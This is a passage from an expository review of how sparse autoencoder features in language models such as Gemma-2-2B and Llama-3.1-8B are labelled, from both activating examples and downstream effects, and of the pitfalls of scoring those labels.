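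Detection scores can hide the difference. Suppose the test uses 100 activating passages and 100 random inactive ones, and the scoring model applies the label perfectly. It gets 75 of the activating passages and 98 or 99 of the inactive ones right, about 87% overall. A much vaguer label that fits 1,000 passages, including the same 150, would still score about 83%, although the feature is active on only 15% of the passages that label fits. The score drops so little because random inactive passages are nearly always easy to reject. EleutherAI recognised this and tried drawing the inactive passages from text that activates similar features, which makes the test harder.

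### Labels that change with the corpus

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 in the last layer asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia text, the top sentences described events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they fitted neither description. A researcher who used only one of these datasets would have labelled the neuron with confidence.

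Neuron 221 was not unusual. The neurons that Bolukbasi and colleagues examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four corpora. Two people agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, compared with 14% of random sets of sentences. But they also agreed on a pattern in 82% of the sets for random directions in the model's activation space. A clear pattern in the top examples is therefore not evidence that a direction has any special role in the model. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to each corpus occupying its own region of the space, and partly to similar sentences lying close together, so that the furthest sentences in any direction tend to resemble one another.

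Some of this may be specific to neurons and to BERT. Paulo and colleagues found that feature labels scored about the same whether or not the text came from the autoencoder's training corpus. Still, a score can reveal this problem only if the test passages come from a different corpus than the examples. OpenAI similarly warned that its GPT-2 labels describe a correlation and could do very badly on other kinds of text.

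An indicator theorist would not be surprised that neuron 221 indicates one thing on Quora and another on Wikipedia, since what a signal indicates depends on its surroundings. But neither pattern would be enough to determine the neuron's content, because any function it has came from the training data, which covers far more than one website. A label from a narrow corpus is evidence about a pattern in that corpus, and the theorist would want to see the pattern hold on text resembling the training data before giving the label more weight.

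### Labels from the strongest examples

Even with a good corpus, the label depends on which activating examples the labelling model sees. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from the top examples were concise, specific and better at rejecting inactive passages than labels written from the whole range of activation strengths, but they missed many of the weaker activations. Sampling across the range covered the weaker activations better, but made some of the labels too broad to mean much. Scoring labels separately on each decile of activation strength shows that accuracy falls toward the weak end for every kind of label, and falls faster for labels written from the top examples.

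Parkhamchuk and Payne report that activations below the top group make up more than 98% of the total. These activations look much noisier than the top group, as the weak activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature did.

On a strict reading of indicator semantics, the label from the top examples is wrong about the feature's content, because most activations occur without the condition it names. The theory also allows the representing state to be *strong* activation, which does indicate the bridge, with weak activation as a different state. But the threshold then needs some justification other than making the label true. Evidence that later layers respond only above some level would help, but activating examples don't provide it.

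### Features that miss cases

In the worked example, the feature was inactive on half of the passages that its label fitted. The label might be too broad, or the feature might miss some cases of what it usually detects. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separate these explanations by leaving the label out. They give a language model 15 activating examples, ask it for ten new texts of the same kind, and define the feature's sensitivity as the proportion that activate it. When they added automatic labels to the prompt in early trials, the new texts were less likely to activate the features, apparently because the labels were often too general.

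They tested 2,061 features from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma-2-2B, and most did well. But of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of labels, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they missed at least half of the new cases. Of those 82, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. Parkhamchuk and Payne cite this work as showing that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity, which considerably overstates the result. The sensitivity figure for each feature is rough because it is based on ten texts.

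People rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate their features as indistinguishable from real activating examples. Real examples got the same rating 83% of the time, so poorly written texts explain few of the failures. Sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from an average of 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. These averages leave out rare features and features that need a long context, which made up 79% of the features in the largest dictionaries. Nobody knows how sensitive those features are.

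Low sensitivity need not be much of a problem for an indicator theorist. A feature can have the labelled content even if it is often inactive when the condition holds, just as a doorbell's ring indicates that someone is at the door even if half of all visitors knock. But the theorist could not conclude from an inactive feature that the condition is absent, which matters a great deal to anyone hoping to catch harmful requests with a "harmful request" feature. The misses might also be systematic, in which case a narrower content would fit the activations equally well.

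### Absorption

One systematic kind of miss comes from how autoencoders train. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes feature 6510 in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, which seems to detect tokens starting with S but is inactive on "short". Feature 1085, which is active on variants of the word "short", is active there instead. Its decoder vector points about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as feature 6510's does, but on this token it is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

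Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by ablation. They asked the model for the first letter of "short", and ablating feature 1085 damaged the answer far more than ablating any other feature. Ablating it had no significant effect once they had removed the part of its vector along the "starts with S" direction.

They call this feature absorption, and it follows from the sparsity penalty. In the loss that Templeton and colleagues used, the penalty for each active feature is λ times its activation times the length of its decoder vector. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activation vector on the token "short" is their sum. Two features, one for each direction, reconstruct the vector perfectly with a penalty of 2λ. A single feature whose decoder vector is the sum of the two also reconstructs it perfectly, but its decoder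 vector has length √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a "short" feature that includes "starts with S", together with an "S" feature that doesn't activate on "short". In a toy model with four known features, absorption happened when one feature appeared only alongside another. When all four appeared independently, the autoencoder recovered them perfectly.

To measure absorption in real models, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the activation vectors, to recognise first letters. They then counted the tokens that the probe got right while the main letter features were all inactive and some other feature, partly aligned with the probe, had by far the largest effect on the answer:

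absorption rate = (number of absorbed tokens) / (number of tokens the probe gets right)

Absorption appeared in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. The measure is probably too low because it ignores cases where several features share the absorption. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the letter information to a later token, so ablating the original token has little effect. According to *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), a later benchmark avoids this problem by directly measuring how much each feature contributes to the probe's direction.

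The best-known remedy is the Matryoshka autoencoder, which has to reconstruct the activation vector from small subsets of its features as well as from the whole dictionary. The small subsets have too few features to cover the specific cases one by one, so the general features need to stay active. In a toy model like Chanin's, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows that an ordinary autoencoder absorbs the general feature and a Matryoshka one does not. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, tested several designs on image models and found that the Matryoshka ones reduce this absorption. But a milder form remains, in which both features are active and the general one gets weaker as the specific one gets stronger. If features in language models behave the same way, the top examples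 of a general feature will tend to leave out its most clear-cut specific cases.

Sparsity can also push the other way, so that one general feature replaces the specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for this case as well and calculate when it pays. Suppose that k related concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, are present together, and that each differs from the shared "fruit" direction by an amount α. If every active feature costs λ, three separate features cost 3λ, and one "fruit" feature costs λ plus an error of 3α². In general, the single feature is cheaper once λ exceeds

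λ_c = α² k / (k − 1)

The predicted value for the switch is 2α² for two concepts and approaches α² as more concepts are present. In synthetic data, the switch happened within 15% of the predicted value in all 30 settings they tried. A labeller would find a "fruit" feature but no "apple" feature in the dictionary, even if the model itself distinguishes apples from other fruit.

The "S" feature is a hard case for a simple indicator theory. Apart from ordinary errors, its activation indicates both "starts with S" and "starts with S and is not 'short'", and the second condition fits the activations better. The feature fails to activate on "short" because of the autoencoder's penalty, and the probe shows that the "starts with S" information is still there on that word, so we should not conclude that the language model has a concept of S-words other than "short". A theorist who ties content to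 function would assign "starts with S" to the direction inside the model and treat the feature as a faulty detector of that direction. The "short" feature indicates both the word and its first letter, since every "short" starts with S, but its activating examples would suggest only the word.

### Activation away from its cause

Labelling models focus mostly on the tokens where a feature is active, but other tokens may be causing the activation. The clearest evidence comes from a feature in CLIP, an image model, that *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) labels "Despair". In the paper's example image, the feature is most active on a patch of background floor, but tracing the activation back to the input showed that spilled pills elsewhere in the picture caused it. The feature is active only when spilled pills and a frowning face appear together.

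They checked their tracing method with insertion tests, in which they added patches of the original image one at a time to a blank image and measured how quickly the feature's activation recovered. It recovered much faster with the patches that the tracing had picked out than with the patches that had the highest activation. They also inspected the first 100 features at each layer by hand. Features that were most active away from their causes were rare in early layers but made up about 14% of those inspected at layer 22.

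The 14% figure can't be assumed to hold for language models, but attention moves information between positions there too, so a feature might be active on a full stop because of something earlier in the sentence. The label "full stops" would then score well on fuzzing if the test passages all contained the same kind of sentence. EleutherAI checks for this in text by putting the activating token among 19 random tokens and seeing whether the feature is still active. If it isn't, the token alone isn't enough to activate the feature, and the label needs to mention the context.

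This is the easiest of the failures for an indicator theorist to handle. A state can indicate something that happens elsewhere, so the feature's activating on a patch of floor is no reason to include the floor in its content. If activation on that patch makes it highly probable that the picture shows pills and a frowning face, that is what the activation indicates.

### An audit of fifty labels

Parkhamchuk and Payne checked how often automated labels fail. They took the first 50 features of a dictionary with about 16,000 features for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, had Delphi label them in one pass, and compared each label with one they had written themselves. To pass, a label had to cover most activations, be short and clear about its limits, survive attempts to find counterexamples, and mention any obvious effect on the output. Nineteen of the 50 failed.

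| Type of failure | Labels |
|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Described the input when the feature was really about the output | 7 |
| Unclear or far too long | 3 |
| Factually wrong | 2 |

The 38% rate is a rough estimate. Even if these 50 features are typical of the dictionary, a sample this small is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 52%, and two people made the judgements by their own criteria. Parkhamchuk and Payne call the first group sensitivity failures, but these failures are faults in the label, whereas Tian and colleagues measure a fault in the feature.

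An indicator theorist would sort the failures differently, counting only the factually wrong labels as simply false about what the feature indicates. One of these was "short substrings", for a feature that is active on tokens ending in "u". The unclear labels may have the content right. One took 89 words to describe a feature that Parkhamchuk and Payne described in 14, as temporal information in announcements of formal events. A label that is too broad can still name something the feature indicates, while one that is too narrow leaves some activations as unexplained errors.

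The agent with the extra tools was meant to do better, but on 27 features its labels averaged 81.6% over three tests, slightly below Delphi's 83.8%. Labels by human experts, who could test prompts and steer the model, averaged only 67.6%, partly because simple labels tend to score higher on these tests. For one feature, Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection, while the human label, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the human labels were more accurate and that the qualifications led the scoring model to make mistakes. That seems plausible, but a label is also harder to check if only a careful human can apply it.

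The scores were least helpful with the seven labels that missed an effect on the output. Feature 11 seems to predict that the next word will relate to applications. A human label that described this scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%. An indicator theorist can accept the human label, just as feature 8827 could indicate that "hair" was coming. But Delphi shows its labelling model only the activating passages, not the tokens the feature promotes.

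## Labelling a feature from its effects downstream

An output label for a feature like number 11 requires evidence beyond the passages that activate it. A researcher can turn the feature up or down and list what changes, or compare its decoder vector with the model's weights. Both methods require first choosing where in the model to look, because a feature can affect many layers. A feature at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, for example, adds its vector to the residual stream, and all 13 remaining layers can read it.

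### Choosing the consumer

Most output labels describe a feature's effect on the final token scores. Training adjusts the model only through those scores, so any function a feature acquired in training must eventually affect them. A list of tokens is also easy to turn into a label, and anyone who plans to steer the model cares about its output. The drawback is that an early feature acts on the scores through dozens of later computations, and its effect may depend heavily on the rest of the text.

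The nearest components that use a feature's output are the attention heads of the next layer, which move information from one position in the text to another. Someone who thinks a part's content depends on its most immediate job would start with them. A feature may matter mainly because it changes which positions the model attends to, without making any particular word more likely. But its effects on a head are changes in vectors and match scores, which are hard to put into words.

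Researchers can also record which features in a later layer's dictionary become more or less active when the earlier feature changes. Later features can stand for things no single token expresses, such as sarcasm. But each later feature needs a label too, and published labels are mostly input labels, so a mistake in the later label would carry over to the earlier one. Templeton and colleagues studied features as intermediate steps, but Liu and Deng point out that this analysis was tied to specific inputs. It shows what a feature contributed to one passage, which is not enough for a general label.

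### Vocabulary projection

The cheapest method needs no text. It multiplies the output matrix W_U by the feature's normalised decoder vector:

w = W_U · Norm(d)

Norm is the rescaling the model applies to its final vector before computing token scores. The result w has one entry per token, with large positive entries for tokens the feature would promote and large negative entries for tokens it would suppress. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, had GPT-4o mini describe the common theme of the top and bottom 50 tokens in one sentence. They estimate that labelling every neuron in the feed-forward layers of Gemma-2-2B this way takes about 140 times less computation than collecting activating examples from 25,000 short passages. The method also works for features that no passage in the corpus activates.

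Suppose a feature adds 2 to the score of "war", −1 to "peace" and 0.5 to "price" per unit of activation, and its activation is 1.5. For simplicity, suppose also that these are the only three tokens and that they start with equal scores. The model turns scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the total. The three powers are e³ ≈ 20.1, e^−1.5 ≈ 0.22 and e^0.75 ≈ 2.1, which add up to about 22.4.

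| Token | Change per unit | Change at activation 1.5 | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| war | +2 | +3 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| peace | −1 | −1.5 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| price | +0.5 | +0.75 | 0.33 | 0.09 |

The score of "price" went up, but its probability fell from 33% to 9% because the score of "war" rose much more. A labeller would therefore count "price" as promoted if they listed score changes, but as suppressed if they listed probability changes. The feature's effect also depends on the starting scores. If "peace" began 5 points ahead, the same feature would raise the probability of "war" from under 1% to about 36%, and the model would still write "peace" most often.

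Projection describes only a feature's direct effect on the output, leaving out everything later layers do in response to it. It also normalises the decoder vector by itself, whereas the model normalises the whole final vector. The order of the tokens in w is therefore more informative than the size of the entries.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried multiplying the encoder and decoder vectors by the embedding matrix and by the output matrix, and kept the decoder with the output matrix. They chose that pair by testing how well the resulting labels predicted activating inputs, which is an odd way to select an output method. This combination also scored only slightly higher than the decoder with the embedding matrix (0.41 against 0.37 on Gemma-2-2B, with overlapping confidence intervals).

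### Amplifying the feature

To include the later layers, one has to run the model. Gur-Arieh and colleagues take 32 random passages of 32 tokens each and record the score of every token in the vocabulary at every position. They then run the same passages with the feature's activation forced to a high value m, and average the differences:

Δ(v) = mean over passages and positions of [score of v with the feature at m − score of v in the ordinary run]

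An explainer model writes the label from the 20 tokens with the largest increases and the 20 with the largest decreases. These changes are causal evidence, which projection does not provide. But a feature is inactive on most random passages, so the method mostly shows what the later layers do with the vector in places where it would not normally appear. A "war" feature that is active in business news may have quite different effects in the middle of a recipe. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced DAFI, a labelling agent that intervenes in passages where the feature is already active, by default at the token where it is most active.

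Arad and colleagues use amplification to check a projection. They run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and add ten times the strongest feature activation on that prompt to the chosen feature. From the feature's 20 top projected tokens, they take the one that now ranks highest among the model's predictions and compute

P = (1 − r / |V|) · p

where r is the token's rank, |V| is the size of the vocabulary and p is the token's probability. The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without it. The "hair" feature, number 8827, scores 0.81, while the "primary" feature, 9508, scores 0.000005. The score can confirm only the tokens that projection has already listed, so it cannot give any credit for the "school" outputs that strong steering with feature 9508 produces. A low score shows that the projection is a poor output label, but the feature may still have an effect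 that deserves one.

### Ablating the feature

Ablation tests the feature at its natural strength. On a passage where feature i has activation z_i, the experimenter replaces the activation vector x with

x′ = x − z_i d_i

and leaves the rest of the computation to run as usual. Any change downstream must come from removing the feature's contribution. In the constructed example, ablation would lower the score of "war" by 3 and of "price" by 0.75, and raise "peace" by 1.5, provided the later layers did nothing else with the vector.

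Ablation stays closer to the model's normal behaviour than steering a feature upward does, because the experimenter never pushes the feature beyond a level that real text produced. But it needs text that activates the feature, and it can miss a real function if other features do the same job. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports a similar effect in Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, using strong downward steering, which goes further than ablation. Suppressing any one of three related features left recipes and car-repair instructions intact, but suppressing all three replaced much of their content with placeholder words.

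### How many features promote a coherent set of words?

Liu and Deng applied projection to whole dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They counted a feature as semantic if its projected tokens passed three tests. The top ten tokens had to be similar in spelling, as "http" and "HTTPS" are, and their vectors in the embedding matrix had to point in similar directions. The scores also had to be concentrated on a few of the top 100 tokens (low entropy). They set each test's cutoff at the median for a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, then applied it to every layer.

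Averaged over layers, 24.0% of features passed in Gemma-2-2B, 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B and 20.8% in Llama-3.1-8B. The features that failed may still have meaning, because each cutoff is a median and so at most half of the features in the reference layer could pass, whatever they were like. About half of the Gemma features pass with looser cutoffs at the 25th percentile, and about 10% pass with stricter ones at the 75th.

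The pattern across depth is much more stable. Across cutoffs from the 25th to the 75th percentile, the ranking of layers on the output side barely changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.95. In both Gemma models the share is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again toward the end. In Llama it starts near zero and rises to over 50% at the last layer. The pattern reversed when Liu and Deng instead multiplied Llama's encoder vectors by the embedding matrix, which shows the tokens a feature recognises. The share was then very high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the model.

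The models probably differ because Llama, unlike Gemma, has separate matrices for input and output tokens, so an early Llama feature that recognises a word need not project onto that word. The high share in Gemma's first layers may therefore consist mostly of input features that look like output features. Llama's pattern fits this explanation, as do Arad and colleagues' output scores, which are near zero in the first half of both Gemma models.

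Liu and Deng also had Llama-3-70B-Instruct decide whether each feature's top five tokens shared one meaning. Its answers agreed well with the three tests (Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But Liu and Deng measured agreement only on features that passed or failed all three tests, leaving out the borderline cases, where disagreement is most likely.

### The ablation test against matched features

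To check that the projections correspond to real effects, Liu and Deng ablated up to 100 semantic features per layer at eight layers each of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each feature, they took the passage that activated it most strongly, cut it off at the token where the feature peaked, and measured how much ablation changed the score of the feature's top projected token. For comparison, they ablated a non-semantic feature from the same layer that was active at the same position and had a decoder vector within 5% of the same length.

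| Median result over layers | Semantic feature | Matched feature |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the top token's score | 0.8 to 7.1 | 0.02 to 0.13 |
| Change in the whole prediction (KL divergence) | 0.02 to 0.38 | 0.0001 to 0.005 |

KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. The semantic feature moved the token more than its match did in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. In Gemma-2-9B the median change was 1.4 at layer 5 and 7.1 at layer 40, as one would expect if late features act more directly on the output.

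The gap is so large that some real difference seems certain, but the comparison is biased toward the semantic features. The passage is the one where the semantic feature is strongest, while the matched feature only has to be active there. Ablation removes the activation times the decoder vector, but the features are matched only on the vector's length. If the matched feature's activation is a tenth as high, ablating it removes a vector a tenth as long.

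A second problem is that Liu and Deng report the absolute size of the change, so a feature that lowers the score of its top token passes the test as easily as one that raises it. This could easily happen in early layers. The word "primary" is rarely followed by another "primary", so a feature that carries information about the previous word could help the model avoid the repetition. The test shows that the feature affects the token's score, but an output label also has to get the direction of the effect right.

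### Reading a feature's role in attention

An attention head computes a query vector and a key vector at every position. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, and brings over more information from positions whose keys match. Liu and Deng project a feature's decoder vector d onto both of a head's matrices in the next layer:

q = Norm(d) · W_Q

k = Norm(d) · W_K

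Here q shows how the feature, when active at a position, changes what that position looks for. The vector k shows how it changes the position's attractiveness to later ones. For feature i as the query and feature j as the key, the match score is

s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d_head

where d_head is the length of the query and key vectors. Converting each feature's scores into shares that add up to 1 gives a simulated attention pattern over the whole dictionary.

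Suppose a feature is active on "she", and in one head its query matches the keys of features for women's names. An output label could be "looks back for the woman mentioned earlier". That label couldn't be found from a list of the tokens the feature promotes, since the feature need not make any name more likely by itself. But the label relies on the labels of the name features, so describing the heads still depends on other features' labels.

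Liu and Deng call a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, more than 95% of its simulated attention goes to ten features. They call a feature a key hub if the ten features that attend to it most give it, on average, more than 25% of their attention.

| Model | Coherent promoted tokens | Query specialists | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.0% | 39.5% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 25.6% | 53.8% | 6.2% |
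| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8% | 9.8% | 0.9% |

These shares also depend on the cutoffs, and a feature needs to qualify in only one of the 16 heads in each layer of Gemma-2-9B. Llama's low figures may partly reflect its larger dictionary (32,768 features against 16,384), because the simulation makes each feature compete with every other one, while in a real run only a small fraction of them would be active.

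Attention scores are largest in the middle layers of all three models, where Gemma has the fewest features with coherent tokens. In the Gemma models, the number of specialists also rises and falls every two layers, matching the way these models alternate between attending to nearby text and to the full text. Llama doesn't alternate and doesn't have this cycle. An autoencoder therefore seems to pick up real properties of the model's architecture.

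Ablation also supports the attention roles. Removing a query specialist changed the attention pattern of the predicted head far more than removing a matched feature did, with median ratios from 43 to about 2,160 across layers. For key hubs the ratios were 9 to 37, but removing a hub typically changed the average attention from later positions by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The features were again matched on decoder vector length but not on activation.

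Liu and Deng found that in both Gemma models, and in Llama from layer 12 onward, features with coherent tokens tend to have lower attention scores than the rest, although the two groups overlap a lot. In Llama's early layers, features that recognise input tokens can have higher attention scores. At least in Gemma, then, someone who labels features from promoted tokens alone will tend to miss the ones that do most to direct attention. Attention scores cover only the next layer, so they miss any feature used mainly by a head beyond it.

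### Scoring an output label

A test of an output label should check whether the label predicts what the feature does to the model's text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues have the model continue three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", for up to 25 tokens each. They do this at four settings of the feature, two positive and two negative, which gives 12 short texts. They then do the same for two other features chosen at random. A judge, GPT-4o mini, reads the label and the three sets of texts and picks the set that fits the label. The label passes if the judge picks the set produced with the labelled feature.

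A judge that only guessed would be right a third of the time, and one that recognised the right set for only a quarter of the labels and guessed for the rest would score 50%. Labels written from promoted tokens generally did better on this test than labels written from activating examples. Three graduate students took the same test on 100 features, and a standard statistical procedure applied to their answers justified using the model as a judge.

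Choosing the alternative features at random makes the test easy for vague labels, just as random inactive passages do in detection. The label "conflict" would probably pass the test for a feature that promotes "war" if the other two features promoted words about birds and spreadsheets. Features with similar effects would make better alternatives. Half of the texts also come from setting the feature to negative values, which an ordinary autoencoder feature never takes, and the published samples from those settings are often unrelated to the label.

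An older method, the intervention scoring that Paulo and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no alternatives. It measures how much more probable the label becomes to a scoring model after it reads steered text:

S = average over prompts of [log p(label | steered text) − log p(label | ordinary text)]

If the label has a probability of one in a million after the ordinary text and one in ten thousand after the steered text, the score for that prompt is log 100, or about 4.6. Very strong steering would make almost any feature easy to interpret, because the model would write the same few words whatever the prompt. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features at a fixed strength, defined as the average KL divergence between the model's ordinary and steered predictions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues adopted this idea, with divergences of 0.25 and 0.5. In the constructed "war" example, activations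 of about 0.6 and 0.87 would meet those targets, while the activation of 1.5 gives a divergence of about 1.26.

Paulo and colleagues tested features at layer 32 of Gemma-2-9B. The intervention scores of output labels had a slight negative correlation with the fuzzing scores of input labels, so features that were hard to label from their inputs tended to be a little easier to label from their effects. One such feature makes the model write words about reputation, but its input label scored only 0.6 on detection, where chance is 0.5. Paulo and colleagues argue that we should expect this for output features, because describing the input would require working out everything the model did to conclude that a reputation word was coming. A poor input label is therefore weak evidence that a feature has no clear meaning. The correlation is too slight to predict which label will work for a given feature,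 and it comes from a single late layer, where output features are most common.

DAFI scores a label against the token changes themselves. Another language model marks which promoted and which suppressed tokens the label covers, and

score = (covered increases − covered decreases) / (all increases)

where all the changes are counted as positive amounts. An early version counted only the promoted tokens, and broad labels could score highly by covering everything. Subtracting the suppressed tokens fixes much of this, as the "war" example shows.

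| Label | Increases covered | Decreases covered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "war" | 2 of 2.5 | 0 | 0.8 |
| "war and peace" | 2 of 2.5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| "war, peace and prices" | 2.5 of 2.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| "war and prices" | 2.5 of 2.5 | 0 | 1.0 |

DAFI's pass mark is 0.5, so "war and peace" fails. But "war and prices" scores highest, even though it only lists the promoted tokens. The score does not measure whether a label names a single idea, so DAFI separately instructs its labelling model to write the narrowest description that fits.

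On 100 features of Gemma-2-2B, DAFI's labels averaged 0.67, against 0.28 for labels from Gur-Arieh and colleagues' amplification method. The comparison is not quite fair, because DAFI revises its labels for up to ten rounds using this score as feedback, and the other labels describe effects on random passages. On a larger set that included these features, DAFI's first attempts averaged only 0.33, so most of its advantage seems to come from revision. It is unclear how much the choice of passages matters.

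### Where output labels go wrong

Every test that uses steered text depends on the steering strength. At low strength even the "hair" feature has no visible effect, so a label can fail because the experimenter chose the wrong strength. The same raw strength can also have very different effects in different models. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured the typical length of the activation vector at the steered layer as 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct, 772 in Gemma-2-2B-it and only 35 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Adding a vector of length 30 would hardly affect the first model and could overwhelm the last.

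Researchers choose steering strength in different ways, which makes their scores hard to compare. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses one fixed strength for every feature, which lowers the scores of features that need more. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) has a judge compare steered text with ordinary text on coherence and movement toward the labelled concept, and keeps each feature's best score over several strengths. Taking the best of several noisy scores will tend to overrate a label.

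Fixing the KL divergence is better, but it doesn't guarantee sensible text. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues raised their targets to 0.5 and 1, the scores stayed similar but the text became more degenerate. A feature labelled as about purchases made the model write "purchase" over and over. They instruct their judge to ignore writing quality and look for the label's words or themes, so broken output can make a label easier to confirm. Automatic checks may not catch the problem. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that the usual detectors, which look for loops and abnormal length, flagged no degenerate text at settings where the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal. They also found that the kind of effect a feature has can change as the strength grows, so a label that passes at one setting may be wrong at another.

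In early layers, projection often just repeats the input label, which a labeller may mistake for independent evidence from the output side. Amplification avoids this but doesn't do well in early layers either. By DAFI's measure, labels from amplification on random passages averaged 0.11 at layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B and 0.46 at layer 24. DAFI's own labels, after revision, scored 0.64 at layer 0, so early features do have effects that a label can describe, though finding them takes more work.

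Finally, some effects don't correspond to any token. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of features that track a token's position in the text. A feature that makes the model's writing more formal would also be hard to label from a token list, because it might slightly raise the probability of hundreds of unremarkable words. Steered text can reveal such an effect, since a reader can notice a change of tone over a paragraph. But even steered text may be uninformative about a feature that mainly directs attention, because the result depends on the earlier text. A feature that makes the model look back for a woman's name has none to find after the prompt "I think". To label it, someone would have to test it on passages that contain a name, which requires already knowing something about its input.

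## How often the two labels disagree, and why

A feature's two labels can differ because one of them is wrong, or because the feature responds to one thing and promotes another. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the labels of 100 features chosen at random from dictionaries of about 16,000 features for Gemma-2-2B. Half came from the residual stream and half from the feed-forward layers. A language model had written one label for each feature from its activating examples and another from its vocabulary projection. The researchers sorted these pairs by hand.

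| Relation | Share | Example of an input label | Output label of the same feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | Genres of storytelling, especially horror, drama and fantasy | Dramatic, horror and suspense genres |
| Composition | 23% | Political events and milestones | Days, weeks, weekends and months |
| Abstraction | 23% | Bird species and wildlife activities | Birdwatching and ornithology |
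| Different | 13% | Notable places, organisations or events | Self-reflection, purpose and generalisation |

"Composition" means the labels describe different aspects of the feature that fit together. "Abstraction" means the output label is a broader version of the input label. The labels disagreed for 36% of the features if abstraction counts as agreement, and for 59% if it doesn't.

These figures are rough. With only 100 features, a measured 13% is compatible with a true share from about 8% to 21%. The sorting also took some judgement. Birdwatching isn't obviously a broader idea than birds, so another reader could have called that pair similar. In the "different" example, the input label ends with "particularly in various contexts", which is vague enough to clash with almost any output label, so the mismatch may come from a poorly written label. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also considered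 only labels that passed both their input and output tests, which probably left out some of the worst mismatches.

### Features that complete a phrase

Gur-Arieh and colleagues introduce the problem using a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Turning it up makes the model more likely to write about war. The input label alone would leave out this effect, and the output label alone might lead someone to think the model has a belief about armed conflict. Together, the labels show that the feature promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war".

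The composition example in the table, feature 5635 at layer 19, works the same way. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, a blog post about the same research, lists "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral" among the words that most activate this feature. The tokens it promotes include "day", "week" and "year". The feature seems to help the model complete phrases like "election year" and "inauguration day".

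Training a model to predict the next token should produce many features like these. A feature that is active on "election" reduces the prediction error if it raises the score of a word that often follows "election", and that word is rarely "election" itself. This kind of mismatch therefore doesn't mean that either label is wrong. A labeller who has both can usually write one description that covers them, such as "promotes units of time after the name of an event".

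### Testing the labels on 12,160 units

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested labels automatically on a much larger set: 4,160 features from Gemma-2-2B, 2,560 from Llama-3.1-8B, 2,880 from GPT-2 small, and 2,560 neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They took the input labels for the dictionary features from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, and had GPT-4o mini write the output labels.

For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro read a label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The researchers recorded the feature's highest activation in each sentence, and the label passed if the average was higher for the first five than for the other five. This test can be lenient, since a single weak activation can be enough to pass. But a rare feature may be inactive in all ten sentences, in which case both averages are zero and the label fails. Neurons are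 seldom at exactly zero, so an uninformative label for a neuron would probably pass about half the time. The input scores for neurons and features are therefore not comparable.

In the output test, a judge saw three sets of text and had to pick the one produced by steering with the feature, so guessing would score 33%. The table gives the percentage of labels that passed the input test, then the percentage that passed the output test, both averaged over layers. The 95% confidence intervals range from ±1.2 to ±2.8 percentage points.

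| Evidence given to the labelling model | Gemma-2-2B, residual stream | Gemma-2-2B, feed-forward | Llama-3.1-8B, residual stream | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating examples | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| Activating examples, best of several labels | – | – | – | 89.8 / 39.0 |
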